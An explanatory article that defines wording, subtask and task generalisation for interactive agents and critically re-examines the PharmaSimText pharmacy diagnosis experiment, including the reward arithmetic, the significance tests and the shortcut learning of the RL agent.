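# Wording, subtask and task generalisation in interactive agents, and how to test each

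## What are the three levels, and where does the distinction come from?

Generalisation, in machine learning, means doing well on inputs that did not occur in training. For a program that sorts photographs, that simply means handling new photographs. An interactive agent acts over several steps and sees how its surroundings respond before choosing each action, so an encounter can be new in several ways. A familiar reply may be worded differently, a familiar problem may have a different solution, or the whole problem may be new. In *Towards Generalizable Agents in Text-Based Educational Environments*, Radmehr, Singla and Käser (2024) named the ability to handle these cases wording, subtask and task generalisation, respectively. Their agents questioned simulated patients in a pharmacy, which is still the easiest example for understanding the three terms.

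### Agents, rewards and training

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition that agents perform actions, observe the effect and use that feedback to adapt their policy. A policy is the rule that picks the next action from what the agent has seen so far. The environment is whatever the agent acts in, simulated or real, with fixed rules for what the agent sees and may do. An episode is one complete run, from the opening message to the final answer or a step limit. In the pharmacy, an episode starts with the patient's complaint and ends when the agent names a cause.

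*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop. At step t the environment is in a state sₜ, and the agent receives only a partial observation oₜ. The agent chooses an action aₜ, and the next state follows with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). Diagnosis is a problem because the agent can't observe the full state. The cause of the illness is part of the state from the start, but the agent sees only the patient's replies and has to infer the cause from them.

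Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error on a reward, a number that the environment returns after an action. In *PharmaSimText*, the longer journal version of their study from 2025, Radmehr, Singla and Käser gave their agent +1 for the right diagnosis, −1 for a wrong one and −0.01 for every interaction, with no reward for asking good questions. Training shifts the policy towards a higher expected value of the sum R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They set γ to 0.9, so if the agent is already certain of the diagnosis, asking one more question lowers the value of the final reward by about a tenth, far more than the explicit penalty of 0.01.

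An RL agent is an agent trained in this way. The one in the pharmacy is a small neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. It learns everything from its training episodes, except for the ready-made numerical representations of sentences it uses. An LLM agent uses a large language model to choose its actions. At every step, a surrounding program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness puts the task, the conversation so far and the permitted actions into a prompt, then converts the model's text into an action. GPT-4, the best-known model in the pharmacy study, already had medical knowledge from its general training. It received any lessons from earlier attempts as notes in the prompt, and the model itself did not change.

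The two categories now overlap. Zhang and colleagues survey work that applies RL to language models over many steps, and *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes RL as a major way of training such agents. The pharmacy study therefore makes a narrower comparison than the labels suggest, between a network trained only on the pharmacy and a language model not trained on it.

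An agent tested on its training episodes may only be repeating what it memorised. Researchers therefore hold out some of the material, keeping it out of training and using it for the test. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two collections of environment instances, one for training and one for testing, and treats the gap in performance between them as a measure of generalisation. What that gap means depends on how the test instances differ from the training ones, and the three levels are an attempt to classify these differences.

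### The pharmacy and the baby with diarrhoea

PharmaSim is a game in which trainee pharmacy assistants practise diagnostic conversation. A customer comes in with a problem, and the player can question the customer, ask the pharmacist for help, search for medicines, inspect the products on the shelf or consult reference notes. The game ends when the player offers a solution. In a post-test, the player then gives three possible causes of the problem, each with a probability and an explanation.

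PharmaSimText, the version Radmehr and colleagues built for agents, reduces this to two kinds of action. The agent can ask about a topic concerning a character, such as the infant's age, or it can announce that it wants to suggest a solution and then name the most probable cause. It also includes a few invented characters purely as distractions.

In one of the two cases from the original game, a father asks for help with his infant's diarrhoea. The four possible causes are a change of diet, teething, a viral infection, and medication that the breastfeeding mother is taking. The player needs the answers to four key questions to tell these causes apart.

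| Key question | The father's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The infant's age | Five months | Too young for teething |
| Intensity of the symptoms | Stools liquid and getting worse, colour normal | Does not fit a viral infection |
| The infant's diet | Pureed vegetables and fruit for the past three days, because of reduced breastfeeding | Unsuitable at this age, so the most probable cause |
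| The mother's medication | Prenatal vitamins, now and then paracetamol | Neither interferes with breastfeeding |

For a test, these inferences only need to stay the same from one episode to the next, though a paediatrician might dispute some of them. Only the diet question points to the cause, while each of the other three rules out another explanation. An agent that goes straight to the diet question can get the diagnosis right without ruling anything out, which is one reason to score the questions separately from the diagnosis, as Radmehr and colleagues do.

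### The same case at each level

Suppose an agent has trained on this case with diet as the correct answer, and in training the father said things like "bowel movements are quite liquid, but the color appears to be normal". In the test he says, "My baby's stools are quite watery, although the color seems to be normal." The baby and the diagnosis are the same; only the wording has changed. Wording generalisation means succeeding despite this change. An agent that has tied its answer to particular strings of words may fail.

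A test of subtask generalisation keeps the father and the baby but changes what is wrong. The mother is taking antibiotics, the baby's diet has not changed, and the correct answer is the mother's medication. Success counts as subtask generalisation if that was never the correct answer for this case in training. The agent may well have heard about the mother's medication many times, but always as something to dismiss. According to Radmehr and colleagues, the agent should carry over what it already knows about the patient and pick out the contrasting piece of information that leads to the new diagnosis.

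For task generalisation, the agent instead sees an adult with joint pain. The possible causes are now osteoarthritis, muscle sprain, tendonitis, bursitis and gout, and there are nine key questions. In one sample conversation, the patient is 78, the pain is mainly in the knees and hips and came on over several weeks, and the joints are stiff for half an hour in the morning. Together these point to osteoarthritis. What the agent learned about purees and teething does not help here, but habits of inquiry can carry over, such as asking about age, onset and medication before settling on a cause. The rules of the environment carry over in full, since the agent still asks about topics and then names a cause. Moving the agent to a web shop or a chemistry laboratory would change those rules too, so cross-environment transfer is a wider step than task generalisation.

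People have gone through almost the same sequence. In *Structuring versus Problematizing* (Güreş, Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2026), 63 apprentice pharmacy technicians first worked on the father's case, where diet was the cause, with help from a pharmacist character that ran on a language model. They then worked without that help on a case with the same four possible causes, where the cause was the mother's antibiotics. The last case involved a mother with breastfeeding problems and worries about her baby. Güreş and colleagues call the second case near transfer and the third far transfer. Scores for identifying and justifying the possible causes averaged about 39% on the near case and between 20% and 24% on the two parts of the far one. The drop is hard to attribute to novelty alone, because the last case was also more complicated, with two patients and three causes for each. The apprentices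 also had an advantage over an RL agent, which gets only a numerical reward, because they saw a worked solution covering all four causes after the first case.

### How GPT-4 and a pharmacy expert made the benchmark

PharmaSim had only two cases, too few for training and testing agents, so Radmehr and colleagues added health problems from the Swiss curriculum for pharmacy assistants. They assigned each problem to a fictional patient of a certain age and sex, and listed possible causes from the textbooks. GPT-4 then wrote the key questions and the patient's reply to each question under each possible illness. A similar prompt covered routine topics such as sleep and allergies. Finally, GPT-4 rephrased each reply nine times, giving ten versions including the original.

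Radmehr and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to reuse a reply wherever two illnesses would lead to the same one, and to make at least two illnesses share a reply to every question. So a patient with an unfamiliar diagnosis should still give many familiar replies, and the agent has to notice the few unfamiliar ones. For the rephrasing, they gave GPT-4 a worked example about a man who has trouble starting to urinate, and six of the example's nine rewordings contain the phrase "initiating the process becomes". If the rest of the benchmark is like that example, its test of wording generalisation is fairly easy.

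A pharmacy expert then reviewed six of the cases. On average, 90% of the replies were medically correct and 86% were realistic, and none gave away the diagnosis. GPT-4 did worst on the key questions, as its lists omitted one to three that the expert thought necessary. Several rounds of correction followed, until every case had full marks. This is reassuring about the medical content, but the marks depend largely on one person's judgement.

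In the 2024 paper, the benchmark had eight cases and 47 pairs of a case and a diagnosis. The 2025 version has seven cases and 37 pairs because a skin case with ten possible causes was dropped, and these figures supersede the earlier ones. (The running text of the 2025 paper still gives averages of seven causes and 7.8 key questions per case, but the averages calculated from its table are 5.3 and 7.4.) Counting pairs rather than diagnoses makes sense because cystitis and stress incontinence each appear in two cases. A variant is a case combined with one correct diagnosis and one wording, so 37 pairs in ten wordings make 370 variants.

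### A sentence about limitations

The names of the levels come from a single sentence in the limitations discussion of the 2024 paper by Radmehr and colleagues. They offer these as "a few possible" levels and say that their own experiments cover only wording, which is all their design could test. They trained each agent on one patient at a time, so no agent faced an unfamiliar patient. For each of that patient's diagnoses, they put 80% of the phrasings into training and split the rest equally between a validation set, used to choose among versions of the agent, and the test set. Every diagnosis in the test had therefore also been a correct answer in training.

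The journal version also reports full results only for wording, though it mentions some initial experiments with new diagnoses. It describes task generalisation as the highest level, which is plausible, but experiments at the wording level cannot establish that ordering.

In other work, "subtask" usually means one step of a longer job. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), which deals with robots, a typical subtask is "Grasp object". *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that breaks a long request into an ordered list of subtasks and works through them. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a subtask is a set number of consecutive steps. An agent could be very good at chaining such steps and still fail when a known patient has a new diagnosis.

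Radmehr and colleagues also use "subtask" in another sense. When they describe their experiments, a subtask is a cause combined with a wording, or a variant of one patient's case. Taken literally, that would make the same diagnosis in new words a new subtask, and wording and subtask generalisation would no longer be distinct. To keep them separate, subtask generalisation has to mean a new correct answer for a known case, whatever words the patient uses.

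## What changes and what stays fixed at each level?

The standard way to describe episodes that differ from one another in reinforcement learning is the contextual Markov decision process. It adds a context c to the ordinary Markov decision process, the loop of states, actions and rewards already described. The environment sets the context at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Like the level number in a video game, the context determines where the episode starts, what the agent observes, how the surroundings respond and what earns a reward. As *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process, only the set of possible actions is the same in every context. In one of the survey's examples, from medicine, each patient is a context, so treating new patients means generalising to new contexts.

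### The pharmacy in symbols

Each variant in the pharmacy is a context c = (k, d, w), where k is the case, d is the correct diagnosis and w is the wording. The father's original story is (infant diarrhoea, change of diet, original wording). The diagnosis d always comes from the list of causes for k, since gout, for example, can't explain a baby's diarrhoea. The actions therefore differ slightly between cases, because the agent can name gout in one case and not in another. The simplest fix is to treat every question and cause in the benchmark as an action and make some of them unavailable in a given case.

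The agent can tell k from the opening complaint and w from every reply, but it has to infer d. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which is about racing unfamiliar vehicles, the agent also doesn't observe the context at test time and must infer it, for example from what has happened so far. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) makes the agent's task easier by assuming that the first state reveals the whole context. In the pharmacy, that would mean giving the agent the diagnosis together with the complaint.

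With this notation, the three levels depend only on what training contained. A held-out variant (k, d, w) tests

- wording generalisation if the pair (k, d) occurred in training, but not in wording w;
- subtask generalisation if case k occurred in training, but never with d as the correct diagnosis;
- task generalisation if case k did not occur in training at all.

Every held-out variant falls into exactly one of these sets. Suppose an agent trains on three of the baby's four diagnoses, each in eight of the ten wordings, for a total of 24 training variants. The other two wordings of each of those three diagnoses give six variants for the wording test. All ten variants of the fourth diagnosis belong to the subtask test, including any with unusual phrasing. The joint-pain case has five diagnoses, and all 50 of its variants belong to the task test.

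A new pair (k, d) can still have familiar parts. For instance, cystitis appears in two of the pharmacy cases, so an agent may have seen it as the answer in one but not in the other. The survey calls this combinatorial interpolation, meaning known values in an unknown combination. If d was never the correct answer anywhere, the agent has to extrapolate, and the survey ranks extrapolation to a new unordered category, such as a diagnosis, as the hardest kind. Interpolation and extrapolation both count as subtask generalisation here, but it would be sensible to report them separately.

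Generalisation also depends on how the agent receives the context. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each context had its own input to a neural network, so a held-out context activated an input that had never been active during training. Scores fell from at least 0.90 on the training contexts to near chance. A more capable agent would have done no better, because nothing connected the new input to the old ones. Generalisation is easier for an agent that reads sentences because, for example, a patient with a new diagnosis still gives many familiar replies.

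### Random samples and systematic shifts

How researchers choose the held-out variants matters as much as the level they belong to. Researchers can pick the variants at random from the same source as the training material. In the usual protocol for Procgen, a collection of video games, agents train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on the full range of levels from the same generator. Researchers can also leave out a whole category. In a grid-world experiment in *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026), the agent had to fetch an object of a given colour. It trained on red, green, yellow and grey, and was tested on blue and purple. A random split of the episodes would almost certainly have put all six colours into training. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) defines two separate test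 sets, one inside the training distribution and one outside it.

At every level, the held-out items can be a random sample or a systematic shift. The pharmacy study held out a random sample of wordings. Holding out all the curt replies, or all those by a second author, would be a systematic shift but would still test only wording. Similarly, one could hold out a randomly chosen diagnosis or every diagnosis that involves medication. A random sample of whole cases is meaningful only if there are enough cases to form a population, and seven are hardly enough.

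### What the agent can reuse

*Before We Adapt* (2026) points out that agents in contextual problems are supposed to exploit structure that the training and test contexts share. The pharmacy's three levels differ in how much structure these contexts share.

| | New wording | New diagnosis | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the environment | Same | Same | Same |
| Patient and possible causes | Same | Same | New |
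| Key questions | Same | Same | New, with some overlap |
| Replies | Same content, new words | Many the same, the decisive ones different | New |
| Correct answer | Same | New | New |
| What can carry over | The questions and the answer | The questions and knowledge of the case | General knowledge and the skill of inquiry |

The key questions belong to the case, so they stay the same under a new diagnosis, but the agent may not have learned to ask them all. Suppose the mother's medication was never the cause in training. Asking about it then never changed the answer and only lowered the value of the final reward, so training pushes the agent to drop the question. When the mother is taking antibiotics, the agent won't find out, even if it could have reasoned well from the reply.

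More exploration might help with this. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents from 40 starting states in a small grid world of four rooms, storing every experience, and varied how long the agents tried random actions. Longer exploration hardly affected training scores, but it improved results from new starting states, even when the doorways were arranged in a way the agents could not have met in training. Similarly, a pharmacy agent that kept asking apparently useless questions would hear more of the replies it might need later. It is hard to guess whether that would be enough, since the grid-world agents could see their whole task from the start.

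### The generalisation gap

The survey's formula for the gap between training and test performance is

GenGap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

Here π is the agent's policy, C_train and C_test are the two sets of contexts, and R is the policy's expected total reward, averaged over the contexts in a set. Using the wording, subtask and task test sets in turn as C_test gives one gap for each level. As an invented example, an agent might name the right diagnosis in 90% of training variants, 85% of reworded variants, 40% of variants with a new diagnosis and 30% of variants from new cases. Its wording, subtask and task gaps would then be 5, 50 and 60 percentage points. All three gaps use the same training score, so comparing two gaps is equivalent to comparing two test scores.

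A small gap doesn't guarantee that an agent is skilled. According to the survey, an agent acting at random will probably have a gap of zero, and the size of a gap may mean little if rewards in training and testing aren't comparable. In the pharmacy, rewards aren't comparable even though the reward rule never changes. With the pharmacy's rewards and discount factor, an agent that asks every key question and then always gives the right answer earns about 0.62 in the baby's case, which has four key questions, and about 0.33 in the joint-pain case, which has nine. The gap between the two cases is about 0.3, even though the agent made no mistakes.

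Accuracy avoids this problem, but the score from guessing depends on the number of possible causes. Guessing is right 25% of the time with the baby's four causes and 20% of the time with the five causes of joint pain, so an agent that has learned nothing would show a gap of five points. The survey recommends looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to choose between agents with similar test scores. That seems right here too, with the number of possible causes reported alongside the results.

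### Why the order need not be one of difficulty

Wording, subtask and task generalisation form a natural sequence because each removes something more that the agent could have memorised. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its own similar levels as increasingly difficult, but it illustrates that order with examples and does not measure it.

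The order can fail, so that an agent does better on a completely unfamiliar patient than on a familiar one with an unfamiliar diagnosis. Suppose the agent has learned that the baby's illness is always one of three things, and the test makes it the fourth. If the agent keeps choosing among the three, it scores 0%, which is worse than guessing. In the joint-pain case it has no such habit, and guessing alone would earn it 20%.

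A change of wording can also be hard, even though the answer stays the same. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested models that combine language, vision and robot control on tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, which presents the STAR-Gen taxonomy. Some changes affected only the instruction, for example "put the orange object on the plate", and left the required movement unchanged. The models were mostly weak on these changes, despite being built on language models. Identifying a carrot by its colour takes more than recognising a synonym, so this isn't purely a test of rewording. Changes that affected only the image generally caused less trouble than those that required new movements, which is closer to the order one would expect.

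The survey ranks the tests only partially, so some have no fixed rank relative to each other. A test gets easier with more training contexts and harder with more unfamiliar factors. There is therefore no obvious way to rank a wording test after training on two phrasings against a task test after training on 500 cases.

### New to whom?

So far, "new" has meant absent from training. That definition is clear enough for an RL agent trained only in the pharmacy, though even that agent starts with some information about wording, because its ready-made sentence representations place similar phrasings close together. The definition is much less clear for a language model. Even if the model has never played the game, its training data almost certainly included the fact that antibiotics can pass into breast milk and upset a baby's stomach. If it gives the right diagnosis, it may have reasoned from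 the father's replies or recalled a common explanation.

An LLM agent can have encountered something in at least three ways. It may have seen it in pretraining, the general training on large amounts of text that produces the model. It may have seen it in fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, possibly on episodes from the environment itself. It may also have a memory that contains it, such as notes on earlier episodes that the harness puts into the prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues define generalisation relative to the fine-tuning data. This is practical because developers usually know what they fine-tuned on and can rarely search all the pretraining data, but it doesn't rule out that the agent encountered the same material in pretraining or through its memory.

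For a model fine-tuned on the baby's other three diagnoses, the variant in which the mother's antibiotics are the cause is a subtask test relative to fine-tuning, even though pretraining probably covered the underlying medicine. A model without fine-tuning might have a note from an earlier episode that the baby's problem was its diet. The variant is then a subtask test relative to the model's memory, and the note may mislead it just as training can mislead an RL agent. For a model with neither fine-tuning nor notes, the case is new within this environment, so the variant is a task test, though the medicine is probably familiar.

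*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on language models, classifies studies by where the shift in the data lies. The shift may lie between pretraining and later training, for example, or at more than one stage ("multiple loci"). The model fine-tuned on three diagnoses and tested on the fourth would probably count as multiple loci, because pharmacy dialogues differ from most pretraining text and the test dialogues differ from those used for fine-tuning. Testing wording in the pharmacy is further complicated because GPT-4 wrote the replies and was also one of the agents. The held-out phrasings were therefore unfamiliar to the RL agent but in GPT-4's own style.

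Memory also complicates the term "zero-shot", which in the survey means that the agent has no prior training in the test contexts or data from them. The agent may adapt within a test episode but may not carry lessons from one test episode to the next. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* defines the condition as no gradient updates, so the network's weights stay fixed during the test. This isn't strict enough for an LLM agent, which could fail on a variant, write down the correct answer and succeed on the next attempt without any change to its weights. A fair zero-shot test has to clear such notes between episodes, or at least exclude any that come from test variants.

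### The same levels under other names

Researchers classify generalisation in several ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues distinguish four levels for LLM agents: instruction, task, environment and domain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes only between in-domain tests, which use unseen tasks from the training environment, and cross-domain tests, which use unseen environments. STAR-Gen sorts changes by whether they affect the image the robot sees, the instruction it receives, the behaviour required of it, or any combination of these. This gives seven categories, within which it lists 22 more specific kinds of change.

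| Level in the pharmacy | Zhang, Yang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Nearest match in STAR-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Instruction | In-domain | Rephrased instruction |
| Subtask | No counterpart | In-domain | Hidden change to an object |
| Task | Task | In-domain | New object |
| Cross-environment transfer | Environment or domain | Cross-domain | No close match |

The matches are rough. Instruction-level generalisation concerns how a user phrases a request, whereas in the pharmacy the patient's replies change, and the agent has to collect those replies as evidence. In the subtask row, a new diagnosis works much like a hidden change in STAR-Gen, such as a different weight or friction, which the robot can't see in the first image but which calls for different behaviour. The father arrives with the same complaint, and only questioning reveals the difference. Yet none of the 13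 kinds of change that Gao and colleagues tested in their main open-source study was hidden.

The word "domain" also causes confusion. Liu and colleagues give shopping on Amazon versus eBay as an example of an in-domain difference. Zhang, Yang and colleagues already count moving from one airline's website to another's as a change of environment, and use "domain" for a broader area such as travel or shopping. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the terms "held-in" and "held-out" environments instead of "domain" in its cross-environment tests, which is clearer.

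"Task" is used even less consistently. Weltevrede and colleagues use it for any context, which would make each of the pharmacy's 370 variants a separate task. In STAR-Gen, the instruction is part of a task's definition, so "pick up carrot" and "pick up the carrot" are strictly two different tasks. An agent that succeeds on "unseen tasks" may therefore have solved a completely new problem, or only handled a familiar instruction with "the" added or removed.

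## What did the original pharmacy experiment show?

When patients used unfamiliar words, the RL agent in the pharmacy experiment named the right cause 99% of the time, though it asked only 29% of the key questions. Radmehr and colleagues also tested a GPT-4 agent and several hybrids of the two. The GPT-4 agent asked more than twice as many key questions as the RL agent but was wrong more often. The RL agent's accuracy suggests that it learned to diagnose, but it may have learned something much cruder.

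### How the agents choose

The RL agent is a deep reinforcement relevance network, a design for text games in which the available actions are sentences. One part of the network encodes the conversation so far, and another encodes a possible action, such as "I want to know about the infant's age". A third part combines the two into a Q-value, the network's estimate of future reward. During training, the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T). The temperature T falls steadily from 1 to 0.001, so the agent explores widely at first and ends up almost always taking the action with the highest Q-value.

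To keep track of the conversation, the agent turns each exchange into a vector using fastText, a ready-made set of word representations, and adds it to a running total:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + e(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the latest question with its reply, e(xₜ) is its vector and hₜ is the total given to the network. Radmehr and colleagues tried five ways of combining the exchanges and kept addition because it made training the most stable. The total doesn't depend on the order of the exchanges, so it reflects what the patient said but not when. Addition also makes rewording fairly harmless, because if the new reply has nearly the same vector as the old one, the total and the scores hardly change. FastText may therefore provide much of the ability to cope with new words, before the network has learned anything about pharmacies.

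The GPT-4 agent's prompt lists the valid actions as functions, such as ask(character, topic). If GPT-4 proposes three invalid actions in a row, the program substitutes the valid action whose text is closest to its last proposal. In the version used for the main results, GPT-4 also gets three attempts at each variant. After each attempt, it writes notes for the next one in the form "X is necessary for Y".

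In the hybrids, one model proposes actions and the other chooses among them. Either the network proposes its five highest-scoring actions to GPT-4, or GPT-4 proposes five actions to the network. For the final diagnosis, the proposer offers only two causes. Radmehr and colleagues also built versions in which the chooser can reject the proposals. With GPT-4 as the language model, the option to reject made no significant difference to accuracy or the share of key questions asked.

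### Training and scoring

Each diagnosis has ten wordings, which the 80/10/10 split divides into eight for training, one for validation and one for testing. The network for the baby with diarrhoea therefore trained on 32 variants and was tested on one new wording of each of the same four diagnoses. Across all seven patients, there were 37 test variants.

Radmehr and colleagues used three scores. Diagnostic accuracy is 1 if the agent names the right cause and 0 otherwise. Conversational completeness is the share of key questions the agent asked. The combined score multiplies the two, so a correct diagnosis after three of four key questions scores 0.75, and any wrong diagnosis scores 0.

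| Agent | Accuracy | Completeness | Combined | Accuracy, one attempt without notes | Completeness, one attempt without notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.99 | 0.29 | about 0.29 | – | – |
| Network proposes, GPT-4 chooses | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 proposes, network chooses | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

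These figures are averages over patients, and guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.20. The network's 0.99 probably reflects very few mistakes. In a single run over seven patients, even one mistake would lower the average to 0.98 or less, so the 0.99 must either average several runs or still include the skin case that the 2025 benchmark left out. With that case included, one mistake among its ten diagnoses would give an average of 0.9875 over eight patients, which rounds to 0.99.

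Radmehr and colleagues also ran the experiment with six other language models, but the results in their text and tables differ for some of them. For instance, when Llama3-70B proposes and the network chooses, accuracy is 0.81 in the text and 0.59 in the table. The GPT-4 figures are safer to rely on.

### Which differences are significant

The experiment firmly supports the claim that the network asks fewer key questions than GPT-4, but only suggests that it diagnoses better. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores could plausibly come from the same distribution, gave p < 0.0001 for completeness, p < 0.001 for the combined score, and p = 0.052 for accuracy, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

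Radmehr and colleagues compared all six pairs of agents, correcting for multiple comparisons. In completeness, GPT-4 alone did not differ significantly from either hybrid, but the other four pairs did differ. On the combined score, every pair differed significantly except GPT-4 alone and the hybrid in which GPT-4 chooses. The hybrid in which GPT-4 proposes therefore had a significantly better combined score than every other agent, although its lead over GPT-4 alone in completeness, 0.82 to 0.67, was not significant.

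These tests probably used only seven or eight patient averages per agent, so not finding a difference is weak evidence that there was none. They also treat the agents' scores as separate groups, although every agent faced the same patients. A paired test would have accounted for some patients being harder than others, and might have settled the question about accuracy.

### What the GPT-4 scores measure

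GPT-4's score of 0.84 is hard to interpret as a measure of how well it handles new wording. The network had trained on eight phrasings of each reply, so the test phrasing was new to it. GPT-4 had no such training, so apart from anything its notes carried over, the test phrasing was no less familiar to it than the other nine. Its score mostly reflects its general ability to diagnose these patients.

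The network also had an advantage unrelated to language, because it learned from repeated rewards which cause the benchmark counts as correct for which replies. GPT-4 had to rely mainly on medical knowledge, and some of its errors may be cases where its medical judgement differed from the answer key.

Radmehr and colleagues describe the notes as lessons from earlier attempts with the same patient and the same diagnosis. If the program also selected notes by diagnosis during the test, it used the correct answer to choose them, and they could contain hints about it. This hardly matters for GPT-4 alone, whose accuracy was 0.82 without notes and 0.84 with them. It matters more for the hybrid in which GPT-4 proposes, whose accuracy rose from 0.89 without notes to 0.98 with them (significant, p = 0.03). That 0.98 is the best result in the experiment, and it is not a zero-shot result because the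 hybrid had the notes.

Notes also made GPT-4's own conversations shorter, because it left out questions that it now treated as redundant. Its completeness fell from 0.71 to 0.67. The difference is far from significant, but a fall is what one would expect from an agent that learns from whether its diagnosis was right.

In the hybrid where the network proposes and GPT-4 chooses, accuracy is 93%. Radmehr and colleagues suggest that the longer conversations lead the network into unfamiliar states, where it proposes worse diagnoses. This is possible, but when GPT-4 proposes and the network chooses, the agent asks even more of the key questions, and the network still picks the right diagnosis 98% of the time. A simpler explanation is that accuracy is higher when the network makes the final choice because it has learned the correct diagnoses.

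That hybrid's completeness is probably high because the network can end the conversation only if GPT-4's list of five actions includes suggesting a solution. Until then, it has to keep asking questions, whether or not the answers are necessary.

### What an extra question is worth

The network's short conversations follow from its reward of +1 for a correct diagnosis, −1 for a wrong one and −0.01 for each interaction. Suppose the agent would be right with probability p if it answered now. Its expected reward is then p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If it asks one more question first, and this raises its average chance of being right to p′, it can expect 2p′ − 1 − 0.01. Leaving discounting aside, the question pays only if

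p′ − p > 0.005

Half a percentage point is a low threshold, so an agent with this reward should ask any question that helps noticeably. It gains nothing from a question that only confirms its diagnosis. Once a reply has settled the diagnosis, each remaining key question lowers the reward by 0.01.

Discounting, which takes a tenth off the final reward for each step of delay, makes the agent more impatient. The question then pays only if

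p′ > (2p − 0.09) / 1.8

An agent with an even chance of being right needs to get to 50.6%, which is about the same bar as before. At 90%, however, it needs to get to 95%. Above 94.5% no question is worth asking, even one that would remove all doubt. (Below 45% the formula has an odd consequence. Even a useless question pays, because it postpones a probable penalty.)

Radmehr and colleagues think the network's low completeness is probably due to its lack of background knowledge and common sense. The arithmetic suggests that the reward alone would be enough to cause it. Murphy and Saenz (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, using an agent that does have medical knowledge. They trained MedGemma, a small language model for medicine, on three simulated clinical tasks with a cost for each question. When only the outcome earned a reward,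 the agent often committed too early, and sometimes it learned to ask only one question. In one simulated case of severe abdominal pain, the best possible strategy collects four findings before choosing emergency treatment, but the agent trained on outcomes committed after one.

Murphy and Saenz also started from a model that had already learned from examples to gather evidence carefully. Reinforcement learning then raised its average reward by making it ask fewer questions, but its performance on high-risk patients got worse. The evidence for that decline is thin, because the held-out set for the diagnostic task contained only two high-risk patients. Still, a lack of medical knowledge is an unlikely explanation for these changes.

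In the diagnostic task, rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty improved held-out results in all three training runs. Other medical agents have similar schemes. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a reward after every turn as well as one for the final diagnosis. In *PCQC* (2026), a fixed model scores alternative questions by how useful their answers are for the diagnosis. Such a reward would probably have raised the pharmacy network's completeness well above 0.29.

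### One question about joint pain

Radmehr and colleagues report two conversations with the patient who has joint pain. The network asks where the pain is, the patient replies that it is mainly in the knees and hips, and the network answers osteoarthritis. The hybrid in which GPT-4 proposes gives the same answer after asking about recent physical activity, the onset of the pain, other medical conditions, age and exercise, among other things. Both get full marks for accuracy, but the network has asked only one of nine key questions. Its conversation receives a discounted reward of about 0.89, compared with about 0.33 for asking all nine.

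The researchers wanted agents that could stand in for learners, and the network's conversation fails by that standard because real students take much longer. *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used records from 234 students who played the pharmacy game, and the median session had 31 actions. The game offers more kinds of action than asking questions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a learner who asks one question and leaves would be unusual.

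It is less clear that the network diagnosed badly. If only osteoarthritis patients in this benchmark mention knees and hips, that reply does identify the disease. A pharmacist who knew there were just five possible diagnoses, each with fixed replies, might stop there too. But the network can do this without connecting the pain to the patient's age or morning stiffness, and without any grounds for excluding gout. It only needs to link one reply to one diagnosis. This is a shortcut, a rule that gets every training case right without the skill the test is supposed to measure.

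GPT-4 was instructed to make at least two illnesses share the same reply to each question. If it did, an agent that always asked a single question would get at most about 80% right on average. The network must sometimes ask a second or third question to separate the diagnoses that share a reply. This fits its completeness of 0.29, or roughly two key questions per conversation. It may have learned a short decision tree for each patient, with just enough questions to tell four to eight known diagnoses apart.

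Such a tree would still work very well on reworded answers. If the patient says "it's mostly my hips and knees", the vector is close to the one from training, and the network follows the same branch. An agent that weighed all the evidence would also succeed. One should expect a score of 0.99 on new wordings from either, especially when the rephrasings are as similar to each other as GPT-4's seem to be.

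Completeness doesn't fully separate them either, because it only counts the questions an agent asks, not how the agent uses the replies. The hybrid with GPT-4 as the proposer asks 82% of the key questions, but its final choice between two causes may still depend on one or two replies. Someone could check this by changing a single reply in a finished conversation, such as the location of the pain, and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

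### New diagnoses and new patients

Such a decision tree has no branch for a diagnosis that was missing from training. Suppose the training data included no patients whose joint pain came from a muscle sprain. If such a patient also mentioned the knees, the network would answer osteoarthritis, and the fall last weekend would never come up. The wording experiment could not have revealed this weakness because its test contained no new diagnoses. In early trials, however, Radmehr and colleagues noticed that the network favoured diagnoses from its training.

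The experiment gives even less evidence about how the network would handle new patients. A network trained on a single patient cannot learn which behaviours are useful for several, so a fair test of task generalisation would require training one network on several patients together.

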